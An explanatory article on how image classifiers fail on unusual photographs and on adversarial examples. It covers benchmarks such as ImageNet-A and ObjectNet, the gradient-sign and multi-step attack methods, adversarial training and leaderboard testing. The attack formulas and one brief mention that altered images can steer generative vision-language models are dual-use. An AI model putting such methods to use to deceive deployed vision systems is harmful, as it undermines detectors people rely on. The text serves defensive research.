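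The researchers downloaded photographs for each label from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. Two ResNet-50 networks then labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct label a score above 15 per cent. They also kept at most 15 photographs of the same mistake, then chose clear photographs of a single object by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80. The whole set has 7,500 photographs.

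ResNet-50 therefore scores near zero on this test by design. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2 per cent, while ordinary classifiers usually get 90 per cent or more on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. The drop doesn't show how often the network fails in use, because the filter removed 89 per cent of the dragonfly photographs as too easy.

The scores of networks not used in the filtering are more informative. If their mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, they should have scored close to their usual 90 per cent. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2 per cent and AlexNet 1.8, so convolutional networks of that period failed on largely the same pictures. Some errors came from familiar spurious cues, such as snow for shovels and feeders for hummingbirds. Others are harder to explain, such as classifiers labelling pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

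| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on pictures with patches swapped between them | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

After fine-tuning on four-fifths of ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 scored below 2 per cent on the remaining fifth, so the pictures don't share one simple feature that a network could learn. The students who built the set estimated human accuracy at about 90 per cent.

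Selection also affects that comparison with people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At that last step, the share who got it right fell by 0.71 on average for people but by only 0.14 for computer models. Ullman's group took this as a sign that people use features that the models lack. But when the cropping stopped where a network failed instead, the fall was fairly large for the network and small for people. ImageNet-A likewise contains only pictures that are hard for a network and that a person had judged to be clear.

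### Household objects posed to order

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem because no model helped to choose its pictures. The researchers paid crowd workers to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app specified an object, one of four rooms to put it in, and a view from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees. The worker lined the object up with an animated box showing one of 50 rotations. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected ones were photographs of a screen, taken by people who didn't own the object.

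The set covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 scored 29 per cent. It correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of plungers, safety pins and drills but fewer than 5 per cent of French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary test, seven people were asked which objects were present and averaged about 95 per cent.

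Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy in the best and worst settings of each control. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for room and viewpoint, and they concluded that the controls account for much of the drop in accuracy. The true effects are probably smaller. The researchers ranked the settings separately for each object after seeing the scores, so some setting would have come out best even if none of them mattered. With about 41 photographs of each object per room, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of four rooms.

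Retraining gives firmer evidence that the pictures are hard. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their own ban on training with ObjectNet's pictures and replaced only the network's last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues later did on Waterbirds. Training the new layer on eight photographs of each object raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29 to 39 per cent, and 64 photographs raised it to 50. On eleven other collections, eight photographs per label had typically added about 37 points. The network's feature vectors may not contain the information needed to recognise a pitcher on its side.

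The size of the drop is disputed. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet's show a room with other things in it. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that Barbu's team had confused finding an object with naming it. He drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 kinds the two datasets share, and gave the networks only the contents of each box. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole photographs. When he ran his own code on both the whole and the cropped photographs, the gain was 20 to 30 points, but his scores on whole photographs were lower than Barbu's. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent.

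Borji still found a large gap, and calculated that adding 25 points to the best published result wouldn't close it. The boxes also give the network help that a user may not be able to provide, because someone has to find the object before drawing a box around it. The higher scores therefore better indicate how a system would perform with a good detector in front of the classifier. Borji also reported that a large number of the photographs are hard even for people. That needn't conflict with the 95 per cent figure, because the remaining 5 per cent of 50,000 is 2,500 photographs.

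### Turned vehicles and a pasted elephant

Large objects such as fire engines are hard to photograph upside down, so *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer graphics, with detailed 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as a traffic light. Inception-v3 labelled 83 per cent of the ordinary views correctly, slightly more than its accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so the graphics were realistic enough for the test. When the researchers placed and turned the objects at random, accuracy for the median object fell to 3 per cent. In some cases, turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose caused an error.

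The failure rate of 97 per cent overstates the everyday risk, because most random poses are rare on a road and some put the object far from the camera, where the network was right less often. But rotation was clearly part of the problem, since the network did far better on balls, which look much the same from every side. A self-driving car also needs to recognise an overturned bus, even though such a sight is rare.

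Rejecting labels with low scores would catch some of these errors, since the median score was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for right ones. It would miss others, because the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with scores of at least 0.7. Training a network on the failing poses, along with the ordinary photographs, didn't help much with unusual poses of other objects of the same kinds, such as a second school bus.

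Unusual surroundings can also cause a detector to make mistakes. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different places in a picture of a living room. One of the strongest detectors of the time often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books that the elephant didn't touch, and relabelled a chair as a couch. When they pasted a keyboard partly over a hot dog in a picture of hot dogs on a table, the detector labelled that hot dog both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another place, it labelled the hot dog on the left a teddy bear.

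The researchers counted such effects in 29 pictures by moving the pasted object across each one in small steps. At 20.6 per cent of positions, the average overlap between the old boxes and the new ones fell below half. When they left out positions where the pasted object covered any of the old boxes, the figure was 4.5 per cent. Most of the disturbance therefore came from hiding part of something, a long-standing problem for detectors. The long-distance effects were real but much less common.

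These errors arise partly because a detector labels a rectangular region that includes some background, using features that also draw on pixels outside the rectangle. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked every pixel inside it that wasn't part of the cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Errors can also spread when the detector discards duplicate boxes, because losing one box may bring back a neighbouring box that it had suppressed. Pasting leaves sharp edges that real photographs don't have, so the editing may have caused some of the failures. Unusual combinations of objects aren't the whole explanation, since copies of an object pasted elsewhere in its own photograph also caused errors.

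### New photographs that were meant to be the same

These tests all changed the pictures on purpose. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues instead tried to match the original ImageNet test. They collected 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNetV2, from Flickr uploads of about the same years, and gave crowd workers almost the same instructions as ImageNet's organisers had. Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

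The obvious suspicion was that a decade of tuning on the same 50,000 validation photographs had produced models that fitted those photographs and little else. In that case later models, which had benefited from more of the tuning, should have lost more. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

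with both accuracies in per cent. An extra point on the old photographs therefore came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues allow that tuning could still have cost every model the same amount, which this comparison couldn't reveal.

The researchers suspected that the new photographs were a little harder. They had matched the new set to the original by the share of crowd workers who agreed that each photograph showed the object. When they instead took the ten photographs per label that workers had chosen most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Average accuracy on the two new sets differed by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best networks developed since AlexNet, even though both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool.

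Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was faulty. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so the measured share who chose it was noisy. If the pool contains many poor photographs, one chosen by seven out of ten workers is more likely to be a poor photograph whose share came out too high by chance than a good one whose share came out too low, so the new set ends up harder than intended. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

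The straight line is surprising, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how it could arise, though not as the true explanation. They give each photograph a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so that Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is 84. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

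Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy gives a number that increases linearly with skill, s. A classifier's transformed accuracy on one test set is therefore a linear function of its transformed accuracy on another. If the sets differ only in mean difficulty, every classifier's transformed accuracy drops by the same amount on the harder one. A shift of 0.34 fits four very different models from the study.

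| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by a shift of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| PNASNet, the best in 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

This calculation does not depend on the kind of network. That would explain why models of very different designs fall on the same line, and why the gap between the two sets shrinks only slowly as the models improve.

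### Models above the line

A better score on unusual pictures may only mean that a model is better at everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy that the line predicts

The prediction comes from ordinary models with the same accuracy on the original test. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in accuracy on the shifted set after a developer applies a remedy. Both measures are needed. For example, if a remedy lowers accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and 5 on ImageNetV2, the model moves about 6 points further above the prediction but is now worse on both sets. Among 204 models, few had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both.

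CLIP changed this in 2021. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The next row gives the results that Jiahui Yu and colleagues reported in 2022 for CoCa, a larger Google model, before any fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 2.7% |
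| CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 90.2% |
| People, rough estimates | – | – | 95% | 90% |

For a model with 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 64.4 per cent on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. The differences are far larger on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the ImageNet-A comparison is biased towards CLIP because the researchers chose pictures that models closely related to ResNet-101 got wrong.

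Unlike earlier models, CLIP learned from captions instead of labels, used a different loss, and trained on 400 million pictures from the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences as explanations for CLIP's robustness and ruled out the captions, the loss and the number of pictures as main causes. Changing the source of the training pictures from ImageNet to YFCC, a broader Flickr collection, had a substantial effect. This makes sense if the web contains mugs on their sides and chairs in gardens, and ImageNet's selection process left most of them out. It is also consistent with a result from Radford's group, in which fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4 per cent but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets.

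Copies of the test pictures in the training data could have inflated these scores, since both ImageNet-A and CLIP's training pictures came from the web. ObjectNet is safer because its photographs were new, its licence forbids training on them, and Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around each so that copies could be traced. According to Radford and colleagues, CLIP's training set was assembled before ObjectNet existed, so copies can't explain CLIP's 72.3 per cent on ObjectNet. Copies are harder to rule out for later models, and few developers publish their training data.

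### What the newest models can still get wrong

Models have largely overcome their old failure on ImageNet-A, where the best now do about as well as the students who built the test. They have overcome most of it on ObjectNet too, but still trailed people by about 12 points in 2022. It is unclear whether that gap has closed, because developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have stopped reporting results on these tests. ImageNet-Hard was meant as a successor, but roughly a third of its labels may be wrong.

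Newer tests mostly don't measure how well the newest models recognise objects in unusual poses. *MAPS* (2026) uses controlled 3D scenes, as Alcorn did, but its 20 models range from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and were all trained only on ImageNet. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes the newest systems, but tests them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, paper folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6 per cent on the standard puzzles and 80.6 per cent on those that the benchmark treats as out of distribution. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6 to 73.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3 to 48.7. Even the strongest models still do considerably worse on unfamiliar material, but puzzle scores are poor evidence of how well they would recognise a chair on its back.

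The closest recent evidence on odd poses is *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, by Netta Ollikka, Amro Abbas and colleagues (2024). People did very well, while the image classifiers tested often failed, as did the vision-language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 did well. All of these models are now old, and Gemini's success suggests that the weakness could already be fixed in 2024.

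### People and machines on the same distorted pictures

Researchers comparing people with classifiers often distort images by adding noise, lowering contrast or reducing a photograph to a line drawing, because they can increase these distortions gradually. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) is the most extensive of these comparisons, with about 85,000 answers from 90 people. The best models beat people on most of the distorted sets, but they had an advantage because people saw each picture only briefly.

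Two observers with equal accuracy can still fail on different pictures, so the study also measured error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80 per cent of pictures, e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 74 per cent of pictures, κ is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

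Models agreed closely with one another, even when their training methods differed, but much less with people. Training on far more pictures often made their errors more like people's. For someone who relies on a classifier, the difference between its errors and people's matters as much as its accuracy, because a person checking its work can't easily guess which pictures it will get wrong.

Much of the human advantage depends on viewing time. When Ollikka and colleagues shortened it, people's accuracy on unusual poses fell to the level of the networks, though people and networks still made different errors. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), David Mayo, Jesse Cummings and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet by how long people needed to see them to name the object. Nearly 90 per cent of the models' benchmark performance came from pictures that people recognised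 easily. The models' accuracy dropped sharply on pictures that people needed longer to recognise, while people given enough time stayed about as accurate as they were on the easy ones.

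## Adversarial examples: small changes that reverse a label

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers started with a photograph of a giant panda that GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on ImageNet, labelled correctly. They raised or lowered every number in the photograph by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

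The altered panda is an adversarial example. Unlike the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A, called "natural adversarial examples", it has no odd pose or setting to explain the error.

### A search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported such pictures a year earlier. They took a picture x that a network f labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

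minimise ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, and every altered pixel must still have a valid brightness. An exact solution is impractical to compute for a large network, so they used an approximate search, which found a barely visible change for every picture they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with a typical change of about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an image file.

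Random changes do far less harm than changes chosen to fool the network. In tests on handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in two of the networks. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still right. Adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost every picture, but in places that random changes rarely reach.

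Other networks also mislabelled some of the altered pictures. Changes designed for one small digit-recognition network caused a second, smaller one to mislabel 20 per cent of the pictures. Some changes also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different pictures, so a quirk of one network's random starting weights can't explain them.

### Many tiny changes added together

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple cause, which a crude classifier can illustrate. The classifier scores each label by multiplying every number in the picture by a weight and adding up the results. Subtracting the "gibbon" weights from the "panda" weights gives the weights for panda's lead over gibbon in raw score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In this example, each weight for the lead is either 0.01 or −0.01, and panda leads by 3.

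Suppose every number changes by one brightness level, or 1/255, going down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change reduces panda's lead by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. These reductions add up, so together they lower the lead by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or 5.9. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is then 388 times smaller, because it grows only with the square root of the number of changes.

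| Change to each number | Effect on panda's lead | New lead | Panda's share against gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 | 95% |
| One level, direction random | about 0.015 either way | 3.0 | 95% |
| One level, direction chosen from the weights | −5.9 | −2.9 | 5% |

In general, the lead moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each value in the picture, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Keeping ε small makes the change invisible, but the lead can still move a lot because n can be very large.

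A deep network isn't a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like one over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. The network's slope can then stand in for the weights:

change = ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to each number)

One method of finding these changes takes a single calculation per picture, very similar to the one that training uses to adjust the weights. On handwritten digits, it made one network wrong 89.4 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The changes were large enough to see but did not hide the digits.

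*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear account. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper tests whether a picture and its altered version fall on the same piece. They don't, and the network bends more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The strict version of the explanation is therefore wrong, though the sum above still works if the slopes only roughly keep their direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that the one-step formula often gives nearly the same picture as a longer search when the changes are small, but is a poor substitute when they are larger.

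### Too few training pictures

Linearity explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a training set large enough for good accuracy on ordinary images may be far too small for good accuracy on adversarial ones.

They showed this in a simple mathematical model with two classes. Each picture is a list of n numbers, and each number is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise of about n^¼. Any single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but a classifier that combines all n can be 99 per cent accurate after training on one picture. Its weights are a copy of that picture, so they are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels out on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can choose changes that make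 its effects add up in the same direction.

The formula ε × m × n shows how many pictures would prevent this. Averaging k training pictures reduces the noise in the weights to about n^¼/√k, which is the m in the formula. The correct class leads by about n, so the attack fails once ε × n^¼/√k is less than 1, or

k > ε²√n

leaving out constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can do much better. The square root of n is about 55 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 388 for one of 224 by 224, so the need for data grows with the size of the picture.

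Real photographs are much more complicated than this, but an experiment on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the idea. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on altered pictures until it classified almost all of them correctly. It then classified only 47 per cent of altered test pictures correctly, compared with about 87 per cent of ordinary ones. The same training on pictures of digits produced about 90 per cent accuracy on altered test digits. Most pixels in those pictures are nearly black or white, so a network can undo small changes by rounding them. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the kind of picture as well as its size.

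### A training set that looks entirely mislabelled

A third explanation is that the network is using real patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label on average. A useful pattern is also robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change to the picture. Patterns that are useful but not robust help the network classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse them. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, just as it doesn't distinguish between a cow and the grass under it.

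Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from such patterns alone. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, almost every label would have looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

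In a second version, the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog might be relabeled as a cat. This is a harder test because the visible shapes consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | A restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
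| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the new networks must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds in ordinary photographs. Networks trained on similar photographs would pick up similar patterns, which also explains why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by pictures altered for a different network.

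Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep only what an attack-resistant network responded to. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's responses instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

The replies narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from visible features, because the alterations change those slightly too. This can't explain the 43.7 per cent accuracy in the other version, where the visible features would lead a network to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are only defects in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful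 but fragile patterns are one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls the defects "adversarial bugs".

People may be able to perceive some of the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations computed from many networks for the same picture, and recognisable shapes appeared, including one like a frog. Much of the apparent static in a single alteration may be specific to one network and hide a shape that many networks share.

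These explanations are compatible. A network trained on too little data learns noisy weights, and it also learns weights that rely on fragile patterns. An attacker can use both, and because the network is nearly linear, their small effects add up.

### Training on the worst version of each picture

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures altered to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits, and it cut the error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard formula:

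min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and δ for a change that alters no pixel value by more than ε. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the weights that keep that loss small. Sagawa's method for the waterbirds also minimised a worst-case loss, but over four groups of pictures rather than over all the permitted versions of each picture.

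Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by a short search:

1. Start from the picture with a small random change.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every number in the picture, and move each number one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any number that has gone beyond the limit ε back to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture.

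For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and searched in seven steps of 2 levels each. Such a search seemed to come close to the maximum loss, because the final losses were all similar when they started from 100,000 random points around the same picture. Networks trained with a single large step learned to handle one-step changes but still failed against a longer search.

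Their network classified 87.3 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same design with ordinary training. It scored 56.1 per cent on pictures altered with the one-step formula, 50.0 per cent on those altered in seven steps and 45.8 per cent on those altered in twenty. The training failed on small networks, some of which ended up giving every picture the same label.

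The method also takes a lot of compute because every search step needs its own pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with the usual ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary step.

### Defences that only looked robust

Mądry's three scores for one network show how much a result depends on the test. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly whatever permitted change is made to them. Testers can try only some of those changes, so the reported figure is an upper limit, and a weak search for harmful changes can make a poor defence look good.

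Many published defences unintentionally blocked the search that testers use to find adversarial examples. If a network first rounds every input number to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually makes no difference after rounding, so the slope is zero and a search that follows the slope has no direction to move in. The network then appears robust in the test. But a change that pushes numbers over a rounding boundary can still fool the network, and a tester can find one by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to calculate the slope.

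*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes two more designs that cause the same trouble. Some defences add randomness, so the slope is different on every run. Others run a long calculation on each picture before labelling it, so finding the slope takes a great deal of computation. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers broke several defences with attacks tailored to each one. Some of those defences had already withstood tailored attacks written by their own developers.

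RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses the same test for every entry. It excludes all three kinds of design because no standard test is known to be reliable for them. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. Two are versions of Mądry's search that choose their own step sizes, a third looks for the smallest change that works, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the slope doesn't stop it. AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original papers reported for almost every defence. It also shows a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard accepts better attacks from outsiders.

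Croce and colleagues acknowledge that excluding some designs may bias the leaderboard. The leaderboard also provides little evidence of how networks handle changes other than the permitted ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that first checks a network for misleading slopes and then attacks it using several measures of the size of a change, because a network that resists one kind of change may fail on another.

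### Current scores and the loss of ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 networks on RobustBench's leaderboards for small changes. The table shows the most robust network on each leaderboard next to the most accurate ordinary network Bunzel found. In the second row, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares).

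| Test | Largest change | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 per number | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so a stronger network could exist that nobody has submitted. If the leaderboard is representative, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points in the seven years after Mądry's paper, and the real gain was larger because the older figure came from a weaker test. Under attacks limited to changes that most people would overlook, the best network still mislabels a quarter of these very simple pictures. On ImageNet, the best network mislabels nearly four in ten pictures under attack,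 about half of which it also mislabels without any attack.

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network also has a different design. Bunzel therefore compared robust networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same design where he could find published figures. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are still rough, because the figures for ordinary networks come from different training recipes, and the CIFAR-100 average rests on only ten networks.

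If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat, because it discourages a network from using fragile patterns that help on those photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the size of the loss depends on the data. In practice, developers can recover part of the lost accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. The best such mixture on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard gets 95.2 per cent of ordinary pictures right.

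Croce and colleagues report that robust networks also tend to be underconfident. A developer who switches to one would need to reset any threshold based on the old network's confidence scores.

### A ceiling near 90 per cent

Larger networks and more pictures have produced much of the progress, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far they could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on sets of up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. Then they fitted the results to a formula:

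loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E doesn't. Worse synthetic pictures raise E and also change B.

In the short term, the formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71 to 73.7 per cent. It indicated that earlier networks had been too large for their amount of training data, and they corrected this. Their network trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, which supports Schmidt's view that a lack of data was part of the problem.

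According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent even with unlimited perfect pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates to a training run at least a hundred million times larger than any in the study. A better training method would also change the formula's constants.

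Tests on people also supported the ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled their best network, and labelled about 64 per cent of them correctly. If they had got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Each of them did at least 21 per cent worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, so the small size of the pictures isn't the only reason for their mistakes.

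Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For about 39 per cent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people rises to 96.5 per cent.

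Three raters from the research team are a very small sample. The pictures were also made to fool one unusually robust network, and the researchers cite earlier work in which pictures made to fool robust networks misled people more than those made for ordinary networks. This makes sense if robust networks rely on patterns closer to the ones people use, since an attacker then has to change something visible. The result therefore doesn't imply that the altered panda would mislead anyone. But a network that scored 100 per cent on this test would have to give the original label to some pictures that now look like something else.

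### Vision-language models

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the 2,629 pictures to GPT-4, which labelled 44.1 per cent correctly, about 20 percentage points below the average person. Nobody had designed the pictures to fool GPT-4, so the result shows only that some alterations also fool a very different model, not how GPT-4 would have done against pictures made to fool it. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

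Answering in words probably doesn't protect a model from adversarial examples. The vision encoder is a neural network with slopes like any other, and the language model depends on its output. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research on altered images that can control what a generative model produces. They also mention doubts that adversarial training is practical for such models, because ordinary training already costs so much. The RobustBench tests cover only classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so their scores don't apply to models that answer in words.

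### Fingers, hot dogs and attackers

Low robust accuracy is a poor guide to accidental mistakes, such as taking a finger for a hot dog. It matters more for a system that someone has a motive to deceive, such as a weapons detector.

The two kinds of mistake may still share a cause. If networks rely on any feature that goes with a label in the training pictures, a hot dog detector might recognise hot dogs partly by fine patterns in the bread or meat. It could then do well in tests but fail when a different camera or heavy compression removes those patterns. None of these studies tested this idea on food.

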